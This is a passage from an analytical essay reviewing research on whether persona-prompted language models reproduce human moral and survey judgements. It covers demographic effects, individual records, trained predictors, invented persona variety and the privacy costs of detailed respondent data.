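Liu and colleagues note that many of their effects match psychological research. For example, conservative personas put more weight on loyalty and authority, and liberal ones on care and fairness. But a model relying on stereotypes would often produce the same differences, so the match is weak evidence that the effects are the right size. Liu and colleagues can't check the sizes because they have no demographic data on the people who originally judged the dilemmas. They chose dilemmas on which human verdicts were evenly balanced, but three of the four models still tended to blame the dilemma's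 author.

The way the researchers posed the dilemma also had a large effect. On a scale from 1 (the author is entirely to blame) to 5 (the others are entirely to blame), GPT-4o's average score was 2.72 when it judged as an outsider, 3.30 when told to imagine being the author, and 1.82 when told to imagine being the author's opponent. Swapping the order of the two options raised Llama 4 Maverick's average from 2.71 to 3.05. A researcher who finds a difference between two personas should check that it is larger than shifts like these.

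### Why the persona explains too much in surveys and so little here

In the European survey data discussed earlier, persona attributes explained around 70% of the variation in models' answers, far more than in people's answers. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, ideology explained less than 1%. The figures differ partly because the first covers 31 attributes together, including stated values, while the second covers only ideology.

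The open models that Xiao and colleagues tested can use a persona, and even exaggerate it, so inability doesn't explain why ideology had so little effect on the dilemmas. These models, which made up most of those tested, have 4 to 32 billion parameters and are weaker than the Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini used in the survey study. But they followed the same personas very closely on a personality questionnaire. Each persona stated whether the person was low, neutral or high on traits such as extraversion. In the models that followed these instructions best, the high and low groups were more than 6 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.1 to 0.5 for typical differences between human groups. By the earlier formula for two equal groups, a distance of 6 gives an explained share of 36/40, or 90%.

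The best explanation is probably how closely an attribute resembles the question. "High extraversion" almost gives the answer to an item about being talkative, just as a stated respect for rules almost gave the answer to the survey's question about obedience. A model can infer little from "libertarian left" about who is to blame in a quarrel between two sisters. Ideology may also have had less effect because it was one of 26 attributes and because the prompt told the model to judge as an impartial third-person observer, which may have encouraged it to set the persona aside.

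It's also unclear whether ideology had too little influence, because Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to the moral items to compare with. In the original Moral Machine experiment, people's politics and religion had very small effects on their decisions, so ideology may explain little of how real people judge specific quarrels too.

Personas can also sway answers to moral dilemmas too much. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), which tries to match each country's Moral Machine preferences, describes a persona prompt as too strong a control, one that overshoots the target. It also cites a comparison in which most of 19 models agreed only weakly with countries' measured preferences. A country's name may give a model a more definite idea of how people treat the old or the law than an ideology gives it of how they would judge a family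 argument.

If this is right, the same persona could affect a simulated user's answers too much on some questions and too little on others. For example, when a developer tests a health assistant, the word "Catholic" might affect a simulated user's view of assisted dying too strongly, yet barely change how the same user judges a nurse who hid a mistake.

### How large an age effect should be

Small differences between a model's answers under different personas are a fault only if real people with those attributes differ more. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) reports a case where they may not. In the study's scenario, a physician learns that a colleague is billing a health insurer for services nobody provided, and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, the authorities or a newspaper. Two groups of 125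 and 742 people had rated the physician's motives and character on six-point scales. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated them on the same scales while simulating Germans with a stated age, gender and student status.

An age difference of 15.7 years changed the models' average motive ratings by at most 0.22 points, and usually by less than 0.10. Student status also mattered little. Wu and Dreher describe this as limited sensitivity, but the small age effect may be realistic. In the British and American data on moral foundations, a 62-year age difference corresponded to 0.78 standard deviations on the binding foundations, or 0.2 for 15.7 years. Many of the human ratings of the physician have a standard deviation of around one point, so 15.7 years might shift them by about 0.2 points. This comparison is rough because the questions are different. The age effect can't be checked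 directly because the published human data don't include individual participants' demographics.

The models differed from people much more clearly in how they judged the physician's motives. Every model rated the physician's wish to help others higher when the physician reported the fraud than when the physician stayed silent, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, but people did not. People also suspected the whistleblower more of wanting to harm others, while the models' ratings of that motive changed little or inconsistently. The models' average ratings of the physician's character did rise and fall across the four situations much as people's did, with correlations of 0.75 or higher.

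The simulated respondents also agreed with each other too much about duty. In two of the four situations, all of Gemini's simulated respondents gave the highest rating to every item about the physician's sense of moral obligation. A developer who checked only the average judgement of character would miss this uniformity.

### Whether opposed groups stay apart

The most direct test compares groups known to disagree. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) did this with Moral Machine data in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*. They defined groups by up to four attributes, such as gender, education, religiosity and country, and measured how far apart the real answers of each pair of groups were. They then had models answer as members of the pairs that disagreed strongly, and correlated the simulated distances with the human ones, as in *Population Fidelity*. A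 faithful simulation would give a correlation close to 1.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| Qwen-72B | −0.07 | −0.29 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | −0.29 | −0.30 |

None of the models came close. The researchers conclude that the models flatten differences between groups, but the design exaggerates the problem. The selected pairs all disagree strongly, so their level of disagreement varies little, which pulls the correlation towards zero. If the correlation across all pairs were 0.5, and distances varied a quarter as much among the selected pairs as among all pairs, the correlation among the selected pairs would be only about 0.14. Groups defined by four attributes can also be small, and small groups may look far apart by chance.

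But this selection doesn't explain why some correlations were clearly negative. *Population Fidelity*, which didn't select opposed pairs, found a median correlation of only 0.06 on non-moral questions. So models probably preserve little of the pattern of disagreement on moral dilemmas, even if −0.30 overstates how badly they do.

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) also collected human answers by group, but on milder questions. Their scenarios set a local custom against a personal preference. In one, a guest in India can wait for the host or start eating while the food is hot. They recruited 200 people from Brazil, India, South Africa, the UK and the US, who gave 4,098 judgements on 63 scenarios. Six models answered the same questions with and without personas that stated a participant's country and demographic attributes.

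Adding personas reduced the average error in the share choosing the personal preference from 0.28 to 0.22 for OLMo and from 0.19 to 0.15 for Qwen, but raised it from 0.09 to 0.13 for DeepSeek. The error changed little for the other three models. The models were also poor at identifying which scenarios divide people, with a correlation of 0.24 at best. Some of this error must come from the human data. The study has about 65 judgements per scenario, spread over two questions and five countries, so each combination of question and country has only six or seven.

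Country had a larger effect than age or gender on both people and models. For people, the country where the scenario took place mattered most, ahead of the participant's own country. Participants agreed with each other least about scenarios set in their own country. Simulating a Polish user by having a model apply Polish norms is therefore risky, because Poles may well disagree more about those norms than about foreign ones.

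Only two of these studies compare simulated groups with human answers from the same groups:

| | Human answers to the same moral questions | Human answers by subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Takemoto | Overall averages | Not used |
| Russo and colleagues | Split of verdicts on each dilemma | No |
| Xiao and colleagues | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Overall verdicts, balanced by design | No |
| Wu and Dreher | Ratings from two samples | No individual demographics |
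| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Borah and colleagues | Yes | Yes |

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), which also concerns whistleblowing, has no human answers, so it can't compare its models' predictions with real behaviour. Its analysis of demographic differences is also preliminary. Suitable human data do exist in the benchmark from Hu and colleagues, which includes three trolley-type dilemmas answered by 19,720 volunteers. Researchers can group these volunteers by country, gender, education, age, politics and religion. The volunteers chose to take part online, so they don't represent their countries, but personas could at least describe the people who answered.

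### Whether richer personas become more alike

Bhattacharyya and colleagues claim that when simple personas all answer alike, adding more detail makes the problem worse. They asked personas about subjects such as advertising, web design and lifestyle. For each persona, they averaged the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, and measured the distances between these averages.

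For a tuned version of Qwen-72B, the average distance was 14.4 when personas stated only age and gender, and 5.9 when they also stated education, decision style and background. With the same additions, the distance fell by about 55% in the other two tuned models and by 23% to 35% in base models.

If moral answers contracted in the same way, the simulation would be wrong. Adding an attribute can't reduce the variation between true conditional means in a given population:

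Var(E[Y | age, gender, education]) ≥ Var(E[Y | age, gender])

The averages for more detailed profiles spread further apart if education is related to people's views, and otherwise stay where they were. But distances between activations don't directly measure how much answers differ, because they can also reflect wording and style. The questions also weren't moral dilemmas.

There is less evidence on moral judgements themselves, and it concerns longer descriptions rather than more attributes. The researchers added 1,200 to 1,500 tokens of text to each of ten personas without changing their attributes. Agreement with human moral judgements hardly changed, falling from 0.82 to 0.78 for the best persona and rising from 0.46 to 0.50 for one of the worst. A longer biography therefore seems to make little difference if it only elaborates on the same facts.

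The choice of persona attributes may matter more. On the Moral Machine, combinations that included gender tended to agree best with human answers, while adding politics or income often made agreement worse. The researchers found these combinations by searching through many, which tends to pick out some that did well by luck. The results also varied by model, and gender and politics together worked well for one version of Qwen. The findings therefore aren't a reliable guide to which attributes to leave out.

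The paper comes from Adobe's research group and co-authors at two universities, and part of it concerns marketing. Simple age-and-gender personas were 70% accurate at predicting whether marketing emails would get many clicks, compared with 59% for detailed customer profiles. An independent comparison would be valuable, because Adobe sells marketing software and the more accurate approach follows the team's own earlier method. Even if that result holds up, predicting email clicks is a different task from predicting what a person thinks is right. An email has one click rate for the whole audience, so personas can predict it well without capturing any disagreement within a group.

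## What information about the individual adds

A demographic profile can't predict how a person differs from others with the same profile, but other facts about that person may. A Catholic woman who thinks patients should be free to refuse treatment is probably more open to assisted dying than one who doesn't, even if the two share every demographic attribute. Split the deviation from the conditional mean into a part h that such facts predict and a remainder e:

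Y = M + h + e

Suppose demographics explain 10% of the variation in an answer. Suppose also that, among people with the same profile, this answer correlates at 0.5 with their answer to a second question. The second answer then accounts for a quarter (0.5²) of the remaining variation, and the explained share rises to

0.10 + 0.90 · 0.25 = 0.325

One relevant answer from the individual raises the highest possible correlation with individuals from 0.32 to 0.57. Such an answer can therefore be more informative than a whole demographic profile, provided the model uses it.

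### A handful of earlier answers

Knowing people's earlier answers has so far improved language models' predictions much less than this. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) used votes from Debate.org, a website whose users took sides on propositions such as "Euthanasia should be legal", in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*. Nine open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters predicted the most recent fifth of each user's votes. On a scale where guessing scores about 50 and perfect prediction scores 100, the models averaged 50.5 with no information about the user, 56.0 with demographics, 56.5 with the user's earlier votes, and 57.8 with both.

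Demographics seem about as informative here as a person's own views, but the demographic profiles included political and religious ideology, which are also views. Earlier votes added little to such a profile on politics and religion, but helped more on subjects like cars and travel. Many of the earlier votes were also unrelated to the question, such as one user's votes on whether mythical animals exist and whether the X-Men would beat the Avengers.

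A Dutch panel that has surveyed the same people for years allows a stricter test. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had three models predict 500 respondents' answers from 2023 using their earlier answers. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4. The last column gives the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers, where 0 means they are identical.

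| Information in the prompt | Answers matched | Distance between distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| The same, plus the most relevant earlier answers | 53.1% | 0.306 |

Adding earlier answers to the background facts raised the match rate by only 2.4 points but brought the distributions about a fifth closer. The larger improvement from the first row to the second may partly come from the prompts simply being different from one another. In the first row, the model answers the same prompt 500 times, so almost any difference between prompts would spread its answers out.

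Jia and colleagues also grouped the real respondents into clusters with similar answers, did the same for the personas, and compared the results. In nearly every setting, the two sets of clusters matched about as poorly as random groupings would, so the personas' added variety didn't reproduce which people resemble each other. The personas were most accurate on questions where people mostly agree and for respondents whose answers were common, which are the cases where information about the individual matters least.

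### Following the label instead of the person

If a prompt contains both a person's demographics and some of their answers, a model may rely on the demographics and neglect the answers. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) tested this with eleven open-weight models and two US surveys, one on economic inequality and one on national identity. Each prompt included eight of a respondent's earlier answers, with or without 15 demographic facts. Adding the demographic facts lowered the error in individual predictions by 3% in the inequality survey and 1% in the national identity survey.

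The record mattered more for differences between groups. The inequality survey contained 1,281 clear differences, such as between income groups or religions. The median model reproduced 22.6% of these differences when given only the earlier answers and 41.8% when also given the record. In a subset of seven models, the record alone did almost as well, at 40.4%. A regression with the same inputs reproduced 82.2%. It had the advantage of learning from other respondents' answers to the same questions, but its success shows that the inputs contained much more information than the models used.

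The researchers then paired each respondent's eight answers with a randomly chosen stranger's demographic record. The models' predictions reproduced 36% of the real differences when grouped by the attributes shown in the prompt. When grouped by the respondents' actual attributes, they reproduced only 12%, compared with 27% for the regression.

People with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks or funds outside a retirement account than people with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000. In the median model, the gap was 51 points between respondents labelled with these two incomes but 2 points between those who actually had them, although their earlier answers offered clues about their finances.

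Wang, Shan and Ku call this label-following. It can reproduce known group differences while drawing very little from the people being simulated. The labels also worked better for circumstances, such as debts and savings, than for attitudes. With the correct record, the median model reproduced 76% of group differences in circumstances but only 22% of those in attitudes. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but in seven of the eleven models, simulated atheists said this more often. Larger models made fewer such errors, but even the best reproduced only about 60% of all the differences.

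### Interviews and long questionnaires

Much longer records do help predict attitudes. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also took the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart. In the 2026 revision of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to 150 survey questions. The researchers removed questions that overlapped with the interview or with other survey questions.

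| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With demographics, a frontier model did only one point better than giving everyone the most common answer. Training hardly changed this. An open-weight model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 62.2% with demographics and 75.2% with interviews and survey answers. The demographic personas therefore did poorly mostly because they contained too little information, not because the models failed to use it.

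The richest prompts closed about two thirds of the accuracy gap between demographics-only prompts and people's own consistency. They matched a conventional prediction method trained on other participants' answers (72.6%), so in this case the prompted model made good use of its information. The simulated answers also became more varied, closing 57% of the shortfall in spread, and views on different questions were less excessively correlated. Much of the added variety must reflect real differences between people, because random noise could have produced both changes but would not have raised accuracy by 12 points.

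The interviews didn't help predict choices about money. Participants played games for real money in which they could share with a stranger, trust one, or contribute to a common fund. The average prediction error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, compared with 0.21 for people's own repeated choices. The simulations also stayed closer than real people to the choices that would earn the most. These games involve fairness and cooperation, so better predictions of what people say about moral questions may not mean better predictions of what they do.

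Other work on long records is less encouraging. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Tianyi Peng and colleagues tested digital twins, simulations of particular people that were each built from the person's answers to more than 500 questions. Earlier work had reported that these twins matched 72% of held-out answers, which is 88% of the rate at which people matched their own answers on a retest. Across 19 new experiments, however, the twins' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the real people's answers. The first of five distortions the researchers list is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins capture too little of what distinguishes one person from another.

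The two studies probably differ so much because one used records more closely related to its questions. Park and colleagues predicted answers about politics, religion and family from an interview and a questionnaire covering similar subjects. Responses in a new experiment may depend on traits that even 500 answers don't reveal. For a question about assisted dying, a short conversation about illness and death could be more useful than a long record of someone's shopping habits and personality.

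### Twenty decisions about kidneys

The clearest test on moral choices gives a model examples of how a person has decided similar cases. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on data from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of patients competing for one kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Each model saw 20 of a person's decisions and predicted the other 20. In a second version, people could also choose to flip a coin.

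| Method | Choosing a patient | Coin flip allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models without examples | 54–64% | 41–52% |
| Prompted models with the person's 20 decisions | 51–64% | 43–54% |
| Decision tree trained on the person's 20 decisions | 76.6% | 71.1% |
| Small neural network trained on the person's 20 decisions | 82.4% | 76.1% |

The examples made almost no difference on average. Without them, the eight models matched 58.6% of the choices between patients, and with them, 58.4%. Some models got worse, such as GPT-4o, which fell from 60.5% to 57.2%. The neural network had no knowledge of medicine or ethics but predicted more than four in five of the same decisions, so the prompt contained information that the language models didn't use.

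Much of the network's success reflects priorities that people share. Dickerson and colleagues also trained a decision tree on 30 decisions from every participant, without identifying who made each one, and it predicted 77.6% of the remaining choices. Learning from one person's own decisions seems to add about 5 percentage points for choices between patients and about 10 when a coin flip is allowed, perhaps because people differ more in when they refuse to choose. These comparisons are approximate because the decision tree was tested on fewer decisions per person. They suggest that the language models missed even the common pattern, which twenty examples should have made fairly clear.

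One explanation is that it is easier for models to use a stated view than to infer a rule from choices. In an interview, a person may say that children should come first. In twenty kidney decisions, the same information is only implicit in how much weight the person gives to dependents compared with age and drinking. A simple test would be to describe the person's apparent priorities in words and see whether the predictions improve.

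The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited most from the examples, improving from 58.5% to 64.2%, and the much stronger models of late 2026 may do considerably better. Without waiting for better models, a developer who already has someone's past decisions could use a small predictor to choose the answer and the language model to put it into words.

### What training on individuals teaches a model

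Training a language model on human decisions works better than showing it examples in a prompt. After training on 30 decisions from each of the 132 people, the open model Qwen-3-14B predicted 76.7% of their remaining choices between patients, up from 58.0%. This is about as accurate as the simple methods trained on everyone's decisions together.

Training also led several models to flip a coin in some cases, as undecided people do, which the models had never done before. But they did not reliably predict when a particular person would be undecided. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

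Training can also make demographics seem more informative than they are. Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues studied this with annotators, the people who label text for machine learning, for instance by marking comments as toxic. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), they found that adding components for groups such as women or older people to a model that already learned each annotator's habits didn't significantly improve its predictions. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), language models trained with annotators' attributes did predict labels better, but largely because they learned the habits of individual annotators rather than patterns shared by demographic groups.

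A detailed demographic profile can identify a single person. If only one annotator in the data is a 34-year-old Black woman with a doctorate, a model can learn how she labels comments and repeat that whenever the profile appears. It has then learned about one annotator rather than a demographic group, and its predictions fail for the next person with the same profile. Researchers can rule this out by testing the model on people whose answers were not in its training data. When Park and colleagues did this, training with demographics gave a match rate only about three points above that of always choosing the most common answer.

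### Invented differences between personas

Collecting personal records is expensive, so some researchers try to restore the missing variety without them. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) starts from the finding that simulated Americans are too ideologically consistent. In three US surveys, the personas' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as those of real people, and party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in them.

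Making the answers more random seems to fix this. If two answers have a true correlation r, their limited reliability lowers the observed correlation to

r · √(reliability A · reliability B)

A correlation of 0.6 between two issues falls to 0.3 if both answers have a reliability of 0.5. The simulated public then has a more realistic correlation, but only because each persona's answers change when the questions are repeated. When real people answered the same questions ten days apart, they switched sides 8.1% of the time. On one model, personas switched 15% to 18% of the time under common methods for making answers less uniform, such as raising the temperature or adding an invented life story.

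Bang and colleagues instead give each persona stable differences drawn at random. Personas vary in how closely they follow politics and how they prioritize six values, such as tradition and fairness. They may also be more liberal or conservative than their party on particular issues, more often if they have little interest in politics, as research on real voters suggests. The method then makes each persona's answers more consistent and adjusts them to match published results for the whole population and for each party.

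With this method, personas on the same model switched sides 7.4% of the time, close to the human rate. In one survey, the error in the pattern of correlations was 1.65 at 90% of human reliability, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two samples of real people. The error was higher when the researchers replaced the added details with hobbies and daily routines, so the content of the details mattered. On GPT-6.1 Sol, however, the results were mixed, and in one comparison simply telling the model that people hold mixed views worked better.

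This variety resembles a real population's, but it can't match particular people. For example, the method might make a persona built from a Democratic voter more conservative than her party on climate policy. That difference is assigned at random, so it isn't evidence of the real voter's views. Bang and colleagues accordingly present their method as a way to simulate a public, not individual respondents.

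### Differences borrowed from other data

Another approach bases the differences between personas on real people's public behaviour. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read individuals' film reviews, shopping histories or answers to other surveys, then describe each person and guess attributes such as age, sex and religion. To simulate a group, the researchers chose 30 personas that seemed to belong to it, asked each for the percentage of people who would choose each answer, and averaged the results.

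Extra detail about the individual rarely helped. On the General Social Survey, the average error was 15.1 percentage points when the prompt stated only the attribute that defined the group, such as "You are male". It was 16.3 points with personas based on shopping histories and 16.9 with those based on film reviews, the same as with no demographic information. Part of the error came from wrong guesses about demographics, which put personas in the wrong groups. For personas based on another opinion survey, using people's true attributes to assign them to groups reduced the error on the General Social Survey from 16.7 to 15.4 points, still no better than stating a single attribute.

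Personas worked better when the researchers built them from a respondent's true demographics and 80% of that person's answers to the General Social Survey, then tested them on the remaining questions. Across three splits of the questions, these personas beat the single-attribute prompt by 0.8 to 2.0 points. This fits the results from interviews and twins, since the survey answers covered subjects closer to the test questions.

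Lee and colleagues argue that a pool of personas can represent variety within a group. But they measured only the group's overall answers, so their study can't show whether the personas differ from each other as real people do.

### The privacy cost

The facts that distinguish someone from others with the same profile can also reveal who that person is. In a public survey file of 6,878 people, Wang, Shan and Ku found that four demographic facts singled out 0.1% of respondents in their sample, eight survey answers singled out 18%, and all twelve together singled out 90%. To find a person in the file, someone would need to know several of that person's answers already, as a colleague or relative might. A two-hour interview about a person's life is much harder to anonymise than a set of survey answers.

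Removing demographic details does little to protect respondents' privacy when the prompt also contains their answers. Cutting the record from 15 facts to four reduced the share of respondents it singled out from 95% to 0.1%, but adding the eight answers to those four facts raised it to 90%. Researchers can keep the data on their own machines by using open-weight models. If they use a hosted model, they pass the record to another company. People who agreed to take a survey may not have expected their data to be used in either way.

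Some uses don't require the respondent's own demographics. A randomly chosen census record improved the open-weight models' estimates of a whole population's views about as much as the respondent's real one. Comparing groups did require the respondent's real details, but mainly the ones that defined the groups. When the researchers removed religion along with four other details, the share of differences between religious groups that the median model reproduced fell from 23% to 13%.

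Religion is especially difficult because it is often relevant to moral views, but European data protection law gives it extra protection. Even with religion in the prompt, the median model reproduced almost none of the real differences in attitudes between religious groups. A developer simulating a Catholic patient's view of assisted dying would do better to ask real patients for consent to use their statements on the subject than to add more demographic details to the prompt.
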